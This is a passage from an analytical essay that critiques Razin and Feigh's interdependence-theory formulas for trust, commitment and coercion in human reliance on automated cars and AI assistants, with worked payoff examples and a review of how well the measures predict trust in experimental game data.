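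The main evidence is a meta-analysis by Benjamin Le and Christopher Agnew (2003), which pooled 52 studies with more than 11,000 participants. Satisfaction, alternatives and investments together accounted for about two thirds of the variation in commitment, and commitment predicted whether relationships lasted. Emily Impett and colleagues (2001) surveyed married couples and followed up about a third of them 18 months later. Their results also fitted the model.

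Abusive relationships are the hardest case for a theory without investments. In a 2006 study of women at a shelter, satisfaction with the abusive relationship was low, but many of the women said they would have lost something important by leaving. The evidence for the role of investments is weaker elsewhere. In Susan Sprecher's study of 197 married couples in Wisconsin, satisfaction and alternatives mattered much more for commitment than investments did.

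Two thirds is very high for social psychology, and may partly reflect the fact that the same people rated their satisfaction, investments and commitment on the same questionnaire. Someone who feels devoted to a partner is likely to answer all three sets of questions positively. Commitment also affects satisfaction, because committed people tend to idealise their partners and belittle the alternatives. The finding that commitment predicts who stays is stronger evidence, because researchers later observe whether people actually stay.

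### Razin and Feigh's formulas

Razin and Feigh (2019), in *Toward Interactional Trust for Humans and Automation*, extended interdependence theory to machines, with the aim of explaining power and commitment as well as trust. Their 2021 paper gives the formulas and tests them. For the trustor, they are:

| Measure | Formula | Thibaut and Kelley's meaning | Razin and Feigh's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
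| RC | ((A11 + A12) − (A21 + A22)) / 2 | Effect of the person's own choice | Commitment to the interaction |
| FC | ((A11 + A21) − (A12 + A22)) / 2 | Effect of the partner's choice | The trustee's power to reward or penalise |
| BC | ((A11 + A22) − (A12 + A21)) / 2 | Effect of how the choices combine | Gain from cooperation |
| TI | 1/2 + RC / (2 × FC) | None, since the index is Gottman's | How freely the trustor trusts |

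RC compares the average outcome of trusting with the average outcome of not trusting, giving equal weight to a trustworthy and an untrustworthy partner. A positive RC means trusting has the better average. Thibaut and Kelley would have said that the person's own choice makes a difference, in favour of trusting. Calling this number commitment is Razin and Feigh's interpretation, so it needs a separate name, payoff commitment.

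Their main example is the driver of the autonomous car from the first section, for whom taking the wheel is worth −50 if the car works and 30 if it is faulty. A successful automated trip is worth 50 and a failure −100. Razin and Feigh divide all payoffs by the largest in absolute size, here 100, so that they can compare people whose payoffs are on different scales. The driver's table becomes:

| | Car works | Car fails |
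|---|---|---|
| Driver trusts the car | 0.5 | −1 |
| Driver takes the wheel | −0.5 | 0.3 |

The measures follow from the formulas:

- RC = ((0.5 − 1) − (−0.5 + 0.3)) / 2 = (−0.5 + 0.2) / 2 = −0.15
- FC = ((0.5 − 0.5) − (−1 + 0.3)) / 2 = (0 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.35
- BC = ((0.5 + 0.3) − (−1 − 0.5)) / 2 = (0.8 + 1.5) / 2 = 1.15
- TI = 0.5 − 0.15 / 0.7 = 0.29

The driver slightly prefers to take the wheel, does better when the car works, and does much better when their choice matches the car's condition. On Victor and Blackburn's index, the driver's dependence is 0.98, close to the maximum.

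Razin and Feigh calculate the same measures for the car, using payoffs that represent the interests of its manufacturer, owners or insurers. The payoff is 30 for a successful trip and −50 for a failure. It is 20 when the driver refuses a working car, because crashes in manual driving make the car look safer, and −10 when the driver refuses a faulty one. Razin and Feigh report an RC of 0.7, an FC of 0.1 and a BC of 0.9, but those figures are correct only if the payoff for refusing a working car is −20. With the payoffs they describe, RC is 1.1, FC is −0.3 and BC is 0.5. The manufacturer has a strong incentive to build a reliable car either way, and the mistake doesn't affect the driver's trust index, which includes only the driver's payoffs.

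The formulas also give a compact version of exposure and improvement, the two conditions for a trust game that concern the trustor. Each condition contains two inequalities, and each inequality matches one about control:

| In payoffs | In control terms |
|---|---|
| A12 is lower than A21 | RC is lower than FC |
| A12 is lower than A22 | RC is lower than BC |
| A11 is higher than A22 | −RC is lower than FC |
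| A11 is higher than A21 | −RC is lower than BC |

For example, FC − RC equals A21 − A12. A situation therefore requires trust only if the trustor's own choice affects their outcomes less than the trustee's choice does, and less than the match between the two choices does. Razin and Feigh consider this close to common sense, since someone who can achieve a goal alone doesn't need to trust anyone.

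### Gottman's trust index

The psychologist John Gottman, who studied couples, wanted a measure of trust that didn't assume partners act rationally. He proposed that people trust a partner they can count on to change their behaviour for the other's benefit, whatever the partner gains from it. His original trust index allowed each partner three actions. In interviews about the history of a relationship, a higher index was associated with closer emotional attunement and lower physiological arousal in the person trusting, and with less negativity and more openness in the partner.

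Razin and Feigh reduced the index to two actions each. Their formula is easier to interpret in this form:

TI = (A11 − A22) / ((A11 − A22) + (A21 − A12))

The first difference is how much better well-placed trust is than well-placed distrust. For the driver, that is 50 − 30 = 20. The second difference is how much worse misplaced trust is than misplaced distrust, which is −50 − (−100) = 50. The index is the first difference divided by the sum of the two, which is 20/70, or about 0.29. If exposure and improvement hold, both differences are positive and the index lies between 0 and 1.

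This version leaves out much of what Gottman wanted to capture. It measures how much the stakes favour trusting and includes nothing about what the trustee does or is likely to do. A car that fails every week therefore has the same index as one that never fails, if the driver's four payoffs are the same. Gottman's findings about couples support the original index, but don't automatically apply to a formula that omits the partner's behaviour. The next section compares the index with the break-even probability, which also depends only on the stakes.

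### When is trust coerced?

Razin and Feigh call trust freely given when TI is between 0.5 and 1, and forced or coerced when it is between 0 and 0.5. In a trust game, FC is always positive because the trustor does better with a trustworthy trustee. If RC is negative, the trustor leans toward refusing. They argue that someone who trusts anyway must be responding to an incentive from the trustee that outweighs this inclination. They count rewards as well as penalties as coercion, so the driver who lets the car drive when TI is 0.29 is coerced by the prospect of a good trip.

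Since FC is always positive, the test depends only on whether RC is negative. "Coerced" therefore means that trusting has a worse average payoff than refusing when the trustee is equally likely to be trustworthy or not. A person may still trust because they think the trustee is very likely to be trustworthy. For example, RC is negative for a passenger who boards a plane, because a crash is so much worse than staying at home, but most people would not say the passenger is coerced.

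FC also can't supply the incentive the argument needs, because it adds the same amount whether or not the trustor trusts, like the sales manager's 5. The driver's incentive to trust a working car comes from BC. If the car works, trusting it yields 50 − (−50) = 100 points more than taking the wheel, which is RC plus BC, or 1.0 on the scale from −1 to 1. Most laboratory games obscure this problem because they set A21 equal to A22, which makes FC and BC identical.

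The everyday meaning of coercion fits the label even less well. The University of Connecticut's *Interdependence* gives bullies and kidnappers as examples of people who threaten anyone who doesn't do as they wish. In a payoff table, such a threat lowers the value of refusing, which raises RC and so moves the trust index toward "freely given".

In the contract example, accepting the answer is worth 10 or −20, while reading the contract alone is worth 7 before effort and 1 after it. Suppose the user's employer also penalises staff who don't use the assistant. FC is 15 throughout if we don't divide by the largest payoff, and that division doesn't affect TI.

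| Situation | Value of refusing | RC | TI | Razin and Feigh's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading takes no effort | 7 | −12 | 0.10 | Coerced |
| Reading costs 6 in effort | 1 | −6 | 0.30 | Coerced |
| Effort of 6 and a penalty of 14 | −13 | 8 | 0.77 | Freely given |
| Effort of 6 and a penalty of 24 | −23 | 18 | 1.10 | Over-committed |

Under TI, a user who could easily do the work alone counts as the most coerced, while a user whose employer threatens them counts as trusting freely until the penalty becomes extreme. The arithmetic is sound and may still predict behaviour, which experiments would have to test. But a low TI is not evidence that anyone pressured the user, so designers can't use the index to tell whether people rely on an assistant against their will.

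### Outside options and over-commitment

The trustor often has more than one possible trustee, such as another app, another car or a colleague. Razin and Feigh bring these options in through the comparison level for alternatives. If the outside option is worth CL_alt, they subtract it from payoff commitment:

RC′ = RC − CL_alt

FC and BC don't change. The effect is the same as adding CL_alt to both outcomes in the bottom row, so refusing becomes more attractive when the alternative is good. This departs from Thibaut and Kelley, who measured every outcome against the alternative. Razin and Feigh in effect assume that someone who doesn't trust this partner takes the outside option.

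That assumption is reasonable for a single decision about whether to rely, but it makes double counting easy. The bottom row of the contract table already includes the value of reading the contract alone. If the user could ask a colleague instead, and that were worth 4, refusing the assistant would be worth 4, not 1 + 4 = 5. The outside option should therefore enter the formula as 3, its advantage over the bottom row. RC then falls from −6 to −9, and TI from 0.30 to 0.20.

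A negative CL_alt means that refusing costs more than the table shows. Razin and Feigh argue that when alternatives are very poor, payoff commitment can rise until the trust index exceeds 1. The trustor then trusts more than the trustee's behaviour warrants, which they describe as coerced overtrust through sunk cost or over-commitment. They give the condition as CL_alt below −2 × FC. The exact condition is less demanding. With the outside option included, TI is above 1 when (RC − CL_alt) / (2 × FC) is above one half, which gives:

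CL_alt < RC − FC

In any trust game, RC is higher than −FC, so RC − FC is higher than −2 × FC. Any alternative that meets Razin and Feigh's condition is therefore poor enough, but a somewhat better one can be poor enough too. For the driver, the exact limit is −0.15 − 0.35 = −0.5, and Razin and Feigh's limit is −0.7.

Suppose the driver is exhausted and far from home, so that taking the wheel carries an extra penalty of 60 points, or −0.6. The bottom row falls from −50 and 30 to −110 and −30, and TI rises to 80/70, or 1.14, even though Razin and Feigh's condition doesn't hold. Taking the wheel from a working car is now worse than trusting one that fails (−110 against −100). The exposure condition therefore no longer holds, as is always the case when TI is above 1, because RC − FC equals A12 − A21.

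Razin and Feigh themselves say that no trust interaction exists when the index is above 1, which is hard to reconcile with calling the same case overtrust. The driver is also not bound to trust the car in every case, because taking the wheel is still much better if the car is going to fail, with a payoff of −30 rather than −100. Trusting is the better choice whether or not the car is going to fail only when the alternative falls below RC − BC, which is −1.3 here. In games where A21 equals A22, the two limits are the same.

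The formula also does not identify a mistake. A driver too tired to drive safely has a good reason to rely on a mediocre car, and Razin and Feigh agree that this is rational. They offer it as an explanation of the sunk cost fallacy, in which people persist with something because of what they have already spent on it. But poor alternatives give people a reason to continue based on future payoffs. Past spending enters the formula only if leaving would forfeit something of value, such as a prepaid subscription or years of notes stored in an assistant. Someone who keeps using a bad assistant only because they paid for it last year has the same future payoffs as someone who got it free, so the formula gives them the same payoff commitment and does not explain the fallacy.

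### Payoff commitment and felt commitment

Razin and Feigh cite Rusbult's and Gottman's research as the origin of their commitment model and take their results as a sign that it replicates in the laboratory. Like Rusbult's measure, their payoff commitment is lower when there are good alternatives. But it leaves out satisfaction, because its formula has no comparison level, and it includes investments only to the extent that they lower the payoff from refusing.

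Felt commitment and payoff commitment can easily differ. Someone who has a 200-page contract due in an hour and opens an assistant for the first time may have high payoff commitment without any attachment to the assistant. Someone who has used the same assistant every day for years may feel strongly committed to it and still have a negative RC for a short letter that they could easily write alone. Felt commitment also lasts from one task to the next, while RC changes whenever the stakes or the effort change. Even the car, which cannot intend to stay in a relationship, has an RC.

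Felt commitment could still influence payoff commitment. If loyal users belittle the alternatives, as committed partners do, they will undervalue refusing, and the payoffs as they see them will have a higher RC than an outsider would calculate. Razin and Feigh gave participants the payoffs and didn't measure how committed they felt, so their data can't show whether this happens. Studies of people's attachment to chatbots use questionnaires to measure whether users want to keep using an assistant, but these don't measure what a user stands to gain or lose by accepting a particular answer.

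## How do the commitment measures differ from expected payoffs?

Payoff commitment, the trust index and the break-even probability all come from the trustor's four payoffs, so algebra can show how much they overlap. In most laboratory games they overlap almost completely, because refusing to trust pays the same whatever the trustee would have done. When the payoff from refusing does depend on what the trustee would have done, the trust index can change while the expected gain from trusting stays the same.

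### A bet at even odds

A trustor who thinks the trustee is trustworthy with probability p can expect this gain from trusting instead of refusing:

gain = p × (A11 − A21) + (1 − p) × (A12 − A22)

Adding the formulas for RC and BC cancels A12 and A22 and leaves A11 − A21, which is the first bracket. Subtracting BC from RC leaves A12 − A22, the second bracket. Therefore:

gain = p × (RC + BC) + (1 − p) × (RC − BC) = RC + (2p − 1) × BC

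For the contract, RC is −6 and BC is 15. If the assistant is right 75% of the time, the gain from accepting is −6 + 0.5 × 15 = 1.5. This equals the difference between the expected payoffs we found earlier, 2.5 for accepting and 1 for working alone.

When p is one half, the BC term disappears and the gain equals RC, so payoff commitment is the expected gain from trusting at even odds. Someone who followed payoff commitment alone would treat every assistant as right half the time. *A Choice Prediction Competition for Social Preferences in Simple Extensive Form Games*, which introduces a contest to predict how people play simple games, calls this kind of rule "Level-1". A Level-1 player chooses whatever pays best if the other player acts at random, so a Level-1 trustor trusts whenever RC is positive.

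FC doesn't appear in the formula because it adds the same amount to both options. In *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010), Candogan and colleagues call this part of a game nonstrategic and separate it from the part that affects which choice is best. In the nonstrategic part, a player's payoff depends only on what the other players do (*Decomposition of games*, 2019). *Representation Theory of the Symmetric Group in Voting Theory and Game Theory* (2015) describes a finer split for games with two players and two actions each, which have eight payoffs. Four dimensions determine the equilibrium and correspond to the two players' RC and BC. Two have no strategic effect and correspond to the players' average payoffs. The other two govern "other behavioral features" and correspond to the players' FC.

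Thibaut and Kelley divided games by kinds of control decades before game theorists arrived at nearly the same division in a different way, though Razin and Feigh credit it to interdependence theory alone. Game theorists usually set FC aside, whereas Razin and Feigh put it in the denominator of the trust index.

### The trust index and the break-even probability

Setting the gain to zero and solving for p gives the break-even probability in control terms:

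p* = 1/2 − RC / (2 × BC)

For the contract, this is 0.5 + 6/30 = 0.7, as before. Razin and Feigh derive the same expression as part of a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, and they say it holds only if the trustee is rational. The equilibrium does require a rational trustee, but a trustor can use the threshold without assuming anything about the trustee's reasoning, because the user only needs an estimate of how often the assistant is right.

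The trust index is 1/2 + RC / (2 × FC), which has the opposite sign and has FC in place of BC. The formulas for FC and BC differ only in that A21 and A22 trade places. If these two payoffs are equal, FC equals BC, and so:

TI = 1 − p*

The contract's trust index of 0.30 and its break-even probability of 0.70 therefore express the same fact. Similarly, a trust index of 0.8 means that trusting is worthwhile if the trustee is trustworthy at least 20% of the time. If people trust more often in games with a high index, they trust more often when the break-even probability is low, as the expected-payoff model also predicts. Data from such games can't show that the trust index explains behaviour better than the break-even probability does, however well the index fits.

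The break-even probability does not equal one minus the trust index for Razin and Feigh's driver, whose payoff for taking the wheel depends on whether the car works. The driver's break-even probability is 0.5 + 0.15/2.3, or about 0.57, but one minus the trust index is 0.71.

### The trustee's incentive

Razin and Feigh also calculate payoff commitment for the trustee, by comparing the average payoff of being trustworthy with the average payoff of being untrustworthy:

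trustee's RC = ((B11 + B21) − (B12 + B22)) / 2

If a trustee who isn't trusted gets the same payoff either way, B21 and B22 cancel, and the trustee's RC and BC both reduce to half of B11 − B12. (Razin and Feigh say at one point that FC and BC become equal for the trustee, but later correctly name RC and BC.) In the $5 game, the trustee's payoff commitment is (10 − 20)/2 = −5. *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust* uses the same difference, with the sign reversed, to measure temptation.

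The equilibrium prediction uses only the sign of this difference. It is the same for a stranger who would gain $1 by betrayal and one who would gain $10, although most people would rather depend on the first. The trustee's payoff commitment is −0.5 for the first stranger and −5 for the second, so it reflects the size of the incentive to betray as well as its sign.

The trustee's payoff commitment is therefore a sensible basis for estimating p. A trustor who considers both the trust index and the trustee's payoff commitment may be comparing a break-even probability with a belief about how the trustee will respond to incentives. An expected-payoff maximiser who knew the trustee's payoffs would make much the same comparison, so evidence that both measures predict trust doesn't show that people care about commitment beyond its use in estimating p. When the trustee is a language model, its payoffs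 are unspecified, and the user has to base p on something else, such as the model's past answers.

When B21 and B22 differ, the incentive to honour trust is the sum of the trustee's RC and BC, which always equals B11 − B12. Razin and Feigh suggest that temptation then means that either RC or BC is negative. One of them must be negative if the trustee is tempted, but a trustee with an RC of −2 and a BC of 5 is not tempted, because honouring trust pays 3 more than betraying it. They also translate temptation into the condition that the trustee's FC is larger than both RC and BC, but that condition means that betraying a trustor pays more than not being trusted. A trustee who gets 30 for honouring trust, 10 for betraying it and 0 if not trusted meets the condition without being tempted.

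### Outside options

With an outside option, the expected gain becomes:

gain = RC − CL_alt + (2p − 1) × BC

The trustor now trusts this partner only if doing so is worth at least CL_alt more than refusing. CL_alt is the extra value of going elsewhere, which economists call an opportunity cost. It raises the break-even probability by CL_alt / (2 × BC). For the user, asking a colleague is worth 3 more than reading the contract alone, so the break-even probability rises by 3/30, from 0.7 to 0.8.

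Razin and Feigh give the same formula but interpret it in two incompatible ways. In one passage, weaker commitment means that the trustee has to be trustworthy more often, which is correct. In another, a good alternative lowers the "expectation of trustworthiness" until it no longer meets the trustor's threshold. This is wrong because a good alternative, such as a helpful colleague, gives the user a reason to demand more accuracy from the assistant but doesn't make the assistant less accurate.

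They also connect the formula with Gottman's finding that couples who "turn toward" each other are less affected by alternatives. They interpret turning toward a partner as a large BC, which reduces the effect of any given alternative. If the reward and penalty in the contract example were ten times larger, BC would be 150, and the colleague's extra 3 would raise the break-even probability by only 0.01. Effort also matters less as stakes rise, by the same arithmetic. The formula is consistent with Gottman's finding, but many theories would predict that couples who get more from each other are harder to separate.

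### A deadline

Suppose the assistant stays the same, but the user now has to find the notice period by this evening, and reading the contract means cancelling other plans. Effort rises from 6 to 18, so the value of working alone falls from 1 to −11.

| | Before the deadline | With the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Value of working alone | 1 | −11 |
| RC | −6 | 6 |
| FC and BC | 15 | 15 |
| Break-even probability | 0.70 | 0.30 |
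| TI | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Razin and Feigh's label | Coerced | Freely given |

Razin and Feigh mention that psychological game theorists have a similar idea, "neediness", which is mathematically the same as a negative CL_alt. A needy trustor will accept a lower chance of good behaviour because refusing has become so unattractive. Unlike "freely given", that description fits this user well.

The difference is clearest with an assistant that is right only 60% of the time. Accepting its answer has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Without the deadline, the user works alone, is right 90% of the time and has an expected payoff of 1. With the deadline, the user accepts the assistant's answer, so their accuracy falls to 60% and their expected payoff to −2. They now rely on a tool they would otherwise have refused, yet according to the index, they give up nothing by trusting it.

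Swapping the two labels wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose there is no deadline, but a right answer from the assistant is worth 50 instead of 10, perhaps because it comes with a full analysis of the contract. The payoffs (A11, A12, A21, A22) are then (50, −20, 1, 1), and TI is 49/70, again 0.70. With the labels swapped, a user who relies on an assistant because it is very useful would count as coerced.

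The index can't distinguish these cases because it depends only on how the four payoffs compare with one another. To decide whether someone was forced, we would also need to know what options they had before and who changed them.

### Where the measures part

Suppose the assistant's provider checks its answers and gives every user a credit worth 8 whenever an answer is wrong, including users who ignored the answer and read the contract themselves. This adds 8 to both A12 and A22, so the payoffs change from (10, −20, 1, 1) to (10, −12, 1, 9). Exposure and improvement still hold.

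The credit can't make accepting more or less attractive, because the user gets it either way. With the assistant that is right 75% of the time, accepting is now worth 4.5 and working alone is worth 3, and the gain is still 1.5. The gain is unchanged at every other value of p too. But FC falls from 15 to 7, because a wrong answer now costs the user less, and this changes the trust index:

| Situation | Payoffs | RC | FC | BC | Break-even | TI |
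|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline, no credit | 10, −20, 1, 1 | −6 | 15 | 15 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| No deadline, credit | 10, −12, 1, 9 | −6 | 7 | 15 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| Deadline, no credit | 10, −20, −11, −11 | 6 | 15 | 15 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Deadline, credit | 10, −12, −11, −3 | 6 | 7 | 15 | 0.30 | 0.93 |

The credit lowers the index when there is no deadline and raises it when there is one. Dividing RC by a smaller FC moves the index further from one half, raising it if it was above one half and lowering it if it was below.

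Dividing the payoffs by the largest one, as Razin and Feigh do, would change RC. When there is no deadline, RC becomes −6/20 = −0.3 without the credit and −6/12 = −0.5 with it. By this measure, the credit seems to reduce the user's commitment, although accepting is as good a choice with the credit as without it.

One of Razin and Feigh's own equations helps explain what the index measures. They describe TI as a break-even value for the chance that the two parties' behaviour fails to match, so that trust meets betrayal or distrust meets a trustworthy partner. If m is the chance of a mismatch, the trustor's gain from trusting is:

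gain = RC + (1 − 2m) × FC

This is zero when m equals TI, and trusting is worthwhile when m is lower. It is also an expected-payoff calculation, but for a trustee who tends to be trustworthy when trusted and untrustworthy when not. Some spouses may behave this way. By responding to trust with trustworthiness, they set the kind of condition that lets fate control influence a choice.

The assistant's answer about the notice period, however, is right or wrong before the user decides whether to accept it. To act on the trust index here, the user would have to believe that refusing the answer makes it more likely to be wrong, and so makes the credit more likely. This assumption is less strange over a longer period, because a user who trusts an assistant may give it more background and get better answers. But for a single answer that already exists, the break-even probability is the correct threshold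 for someone maximising expected payoff.

### Do people respond to payoffs they can't affect?

People may respond to fate control even when it doesn't affect which choice is best. *Do Nonstrategic Considerations Matter for Behavior in Games?* (García-Galocha, Iñarra and Iriberri, 2022) tested this with 200 people who played 11 games for money, with three choices per player in each game. Some games had versions that differed only in their nonstrategic payoffs, so for any given choice by the partner, switching between two choices changed a player's payoff by the same amount in every version.

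In one set of three games, the equilibrium in the original version paid one player €9.15 and the other €6.32, and no other pair of choices was better for either player. In the last version, the equilibrium paid €5.15 and €2.32, while another pair of choices paid €11.71 and €10.02. The share of people who made the equilibrium choice fell from 90% to 55.5% in one role and from 56.5% to 38% in the other. García-Galocha and colleagues report that Jessie and Kendall had also found such effects in games where each player had two choices.

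These results count against any theory in which only strategic payoffs matter, but they don't show that people follow something like the trust index. The researchers changed both players' payoffs, and behaviour shifted most when the change made a new outcome best for the two players together. People may have wanted that outcome for their partner's sake as well as their own. They may also have expected their partner to aim for it, which would change p and therefore the best choice for someone who cared only about money.

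García-Galocha and colleagues also tested a rule based only on nonstrategic payoffs, in which each player chooses whatever gives the partner the highest total payoff. In an intermediate version of the same game, this rule, the equilibrium and the best joint outcome each required a different choice. Only 7.5% of players in one role and 18% in the other followed the rule. The researchers found little evidence that people use it except where it leads to the best joint outcome.

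An assistant would make a cleaner test because most users presumably don't choose an answer to benefit it, and an experimenter can fix its accuracy and tell participants how accurate it is. If a credit that people get whether or not they accept the assistant's answers still changed how often they accepted them, neither generosity nor expectations about the assistant would explain why. Combining the credit with the deadline would make the test stricter. If people act on the trust index, the credit should reduce reliance without a deadline and increase it with one, whereas the expected-payoff model predicts no change in either case. The credit would have to be small, because the model's prediction assumes that an extra 8 is worth the same to someone who has just lost 20 as to someone who hasn't.

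### Motives that aren't in the table

A defender of the relational account can reply that all these calculations use the given payoffs of 10, −20, 1 and 1, while people act on payoffs transformed by other considerations. Razin and Feigh emphasise that interdependence theory includes symbolic outcomes, such as a good reputation for following a norm or the pleasure of meeting someone's needs. People may also take turns or consider future interactions. A long-standing user of an assistant may feel loyal to it or dislike starting again with another.

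The reply is plausible as an account of people, but it doesn't justify the trust index. The index is calculated from the same four payoffs, so it omits whatever they omit. For example, a new user and a loyal user with the same payoffs have the same index. If we calculate the index from the transformed payoffs instead, we can calculate the break-even probability from them too, and the two remain equivalent whenever refusing has the same payoff either way.

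Shared history is even more of a problem for the trust index. A user who has seen an assistant get fifty contracts right has good reason to raise p, and the expected-payoff model accounts for that change. The trust index changes only if the history also changes the payoffs.

Participants in Dunning and colleagues' study expected to feel agitated if they didn't trust the stranger, which Razin and Feigh interpret as greater commitment. In the payoff table, the agitation lowers the value of keeping the $5, just as the deadline lowers the value of reading the contract.

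We can estimate how bad refusing would have to feel for people to give the $5 away. On a scale where $10 is worth 10 and nothing is worth 0, someone who demands a 62% chance before gambling the $5 values keeping it at 6.2. The same participants put the chance of getting money back at 45% on average, so giving the $5 away was worth 4.5 to them. Refusing would have had to feel bad enough to lower the value of keeping the money by 1.7. In the other study, the values are 7.5 and 5.9, a difference of 1.6. These are averages, so we can infer little from them about any one person. The calculation is the same whether we call the 1.7 a psychological cost or a source of commitment.

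I inferred the discomfort from the behaviour it is meant to explain, so the calculation doesn't test the payoff model. The relational account has the same problem if researchers choose the transformation after seeing the behaviour.

The model can be tested if its payoffs are fixed in advance. Suppose loyalty makes accepting an assistant's answer worth 3 more to a user, whether or not the answer is right. Under the original contract, this lowers the break-even probability by 3/30, from 0.70 to 0.60. If the reward and penalty are ten times larger, the break-even probability falls by only 3/300, from 0.88 to 0.87. Loyal and new users should therefore behave differently at low stakes, with the difference nearly disappearing at high stakes.

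Researchers could measure loyalty with a questionnaire, use low-stakes tasks to estimate how much loyalty is worth to users, and then raise the stakes. If loyal and new users were told the same accuracy figures, and loyal users still accepted answers at much lower accuracy at the higher stakes, a fixed payoff for loyalty could not explain the difference. Loyal users might have stopped weighing the stakes at all, which is closer to what most people mean by commitment than anything in the formula for RC.

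## Which measures predict trust better in experiments?

Razin and Feigh tested their measures on two sets of decisions. The first came from a competition to predict how students would play simple games for money. Refusing to trust always paid the same in those games, so the trust index and the break-even probability carried the same information. The second came from written scenarios in which the payoff from refusing could depend on the trustee. The interdependence measures did better than the equilibrium prediction on both sets, but that prediction is easy to beat, and the evidence that the measures do better than other models of trust is much weaker.

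### The competition data

Eyal Ert, Ido Erev and Alvin Roth announced the competition in 2011 in *A Choice Prediction Competition for Social Preferences in Simple Extensive Form Games*. In each game, the first player can end the game at once, which fixes both players' payoffs. Otherwise, the second player chooses between two other pairs of payoffs. In one game, the first player can keep $4 or let the second player decide whether the first gets $6 or nothing. An algorithm drew the payoffs roughly at random between −$8 and $8.

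The organisers published the results of 120 games for contestants to fit their models, and held back the results of another 120 to test those models. In the first set, 116 students at Harvard each played 60 games, with a new partner every time and without being told what anyone had chosen. About 29 students took the first player's role in each game. Everyone received $20, plus or minus their payoff in one random game. Razin and Feigh write that these 116 students played all 240 games, but Ert and colleagues planned the second set for different students from the same pool.

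Razin and Feigh kept only the games that met the exposure and improvement conditions, which left 47 for fitting and 59 for testing. In these games, the first player's payoff from ending the game lies between their other two possible payoffs, so the first player is a trustor and the second a trustee. Razin and Feigh did not require that the trustee gain by betraying trust. In 19 of the 47 fitting games, the trustee earned more by honouring trust than by betraying it, so the equilibrium prediction was that everyone would trust. The competition's own definition of a trust game is stricter, and only about 4% of randomly drawn games meet it.

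### How close the models came

Each model predicts what share of trustors will trust in each game. The error is the squared gap between the predicted and actual shares, averaged over the games. The models from the competition were:

- **Seven strategies:** players follow one of several simple rules. In the original fit, trustors chose the equilibrium action 44% of the time, treated the partner as acting at random 19% of the time, and assumed the worst 19% of the time. The remaining rules concern equality, joint payoffs and the weaker player.
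- **Inequality aversion:** players dislike getting more or less than their partner.
- **Equity and reciprocity:** players want a good payoff and an equal share of the total.
- **Charness–Rabin:** players care about their partner's payoff, and trustees also care whether the trustor has behaved badly.

Razin and Feigh compared these with statistical models that could use both the interdependence measures and the seven strategies. The best was a boosted ensemble, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees.

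| Model | Error, 47 fitting games | Error, 59 test games | Typical miss, test games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium prediction | 0.1288 | 0.0432 | 21 points |
| Charness–Rabin | 0.0729 | 0.0626 | 25 points |
| Equity and reciprocity | 0.0378 | 0.0509 | 23 points |
| Seven strategies | 0.0802 | 0.0373 | 19 points |
| Inequality aversion | 0.0336 | 0.0229 | 15 points |
| Linear regression | 0.0183 | 0.0218 | 15 points |
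| Boosted ensemble | 0.0052 | 0.0141 | 12 points |

The last column is the square root of the test error, in percentage points.

The equilibrium prediction is 0% or 100% trust in nearly every game, while a regression can predict intermediate rates such as 30%. Much of the equilibrium prediction's error comes from this restriction. If we instead predict 65% trust where the equilibrium prediction is trust and 20% where it is no trust, the error on the published choices in the 47 fitting games falls from 0.129 to about 0.037. The linear regression's error is 0.018, so this change closes most of the gap without any interdependence measure.

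Inequality aversion had a test error of 0.0229, very close to the 0.0218 of a linear regression that left out the trustor's FC. With FC included, the regression's error was 0.0244, so which of the two predicts better depends on whether the regression includes FC.

The inequality aversion model has a lot in common with the expected-payoff model. In the version that Ert and colleagues used, the trustor doesn't know what kind of partner they have and maximises expected utility given how tastes vary among players. When the model was fitted to all 120 games, a trustor lost at most 5 cents' worth of satisfaction for each dollar they were ahead and 1 cent for each dollar they were behind. This fit describes people who care almost entirely about their own expected money and choose with some randomness. Razin and Feigh refitted the model to the trust games and may have obtained different weights.

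The boosted ensemble is the best evidence for the interdependence measures. Its predictions missed by 12 points, compared with 15 for inequality aversion. With only 29 trustors per game, chance alone would give even a perfect model an error of about 0.005. The ensemble's error was that low on the fitting games, which suggests that it was fitted to some of the noise. Its error on the test games was nearly three times as large but still the lowest of any model.

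Spiliopoulos and Ortmann, in *Model comparisons using tournaments*, show roughly how much such rankings depend on which games are in which set. They fitted the seven strategies to one set of 120 games and tested them on the other, then swapped the sets. The typical miss for trustors changed from 9.0 points to 10.8. The winning entry had beaten the seven strategies by only 0.6 points, so they concluded that the difference was not significant. The linear regression's lead over inequality aversion is about 0.4 points. The ensemble's lead of about 3 points is harder to dismiss, although results from 59 games should vary more than results from 120.

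### A rival that did too badly

The errors that Razin and Feigh report for the seven strategies are hard to reconcile with those from the competition. Ert and colleagues report an error of 0.0121 for trustors across all 120 fitting games, for a total squared error of 120 × 0.0121 = 1.45. Even if all of it came from the 47 trust games, the average error in those games would be 1.45/47, or 0.031. Razin and Feigh report 0.080, although they had readjusted the model's weights to minimize the error, which should have left it no higher than 0.031.

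The test games have the same problem. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann found an error of 9.0 points on the same test set, which implies a total squared error of 120 × 0.0081 = 0.97. Even if all of it came from the 59 trust games, that would be about 0.017 per game, less than half the 0.0373 in the table. With that figure, the seven strategies would beat the linear regression and every other model Razin and Feigh tried except the boosted ensemble. They might beat the ensemble too, since some of the error must have come from the other 61 games.

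Part of the discrepancy may arise because Razin and Feigh divided each player's payoffs by that player's largest payoff. If they also did this for the competition's models, they distorted every rule that compares the two players. After the division, an outcome that pays one player $8 and the other $2 looks equal if those are their largest payoffs. This can't explain the whole discrepancy, because the rules that compare players had little weight in the original model. Until someone reruns the comparison, the competition data don't support the claim that interdependence measures are the strongest predictors of trust.

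Razin and Feigh's table also did not include the competition's winners. According to Spiliopoulos and Ortmann, the four best entries for predicting trustors all started from the seven strategies and added fear of punishment and beliefs about the second player. So the most successful contestants improved their predictions partly by modelling what trustors expected.

### Expectations and thresholds

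The boosted ensemble ended up using only two measures, the trustee's payoff commitment and the trust index. As the previous section showed, the first is a clue to how likely the trustee is to be honest, and in games like these the second is one minus the break-even probability. A trustor would use the same information when comparing the believed probability that the trustee is honest with the break-even probability.

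We can see both in the choices that Ert and colleagues published for the 47 fitting games. The table gives the average share of trustors who trusted.

| | Break-even probability below one half | Break-even probability of one half or more |
|---|---|---|
| Trustee gains by honouring trust | 92% (6 games) | 53% (13 games) |
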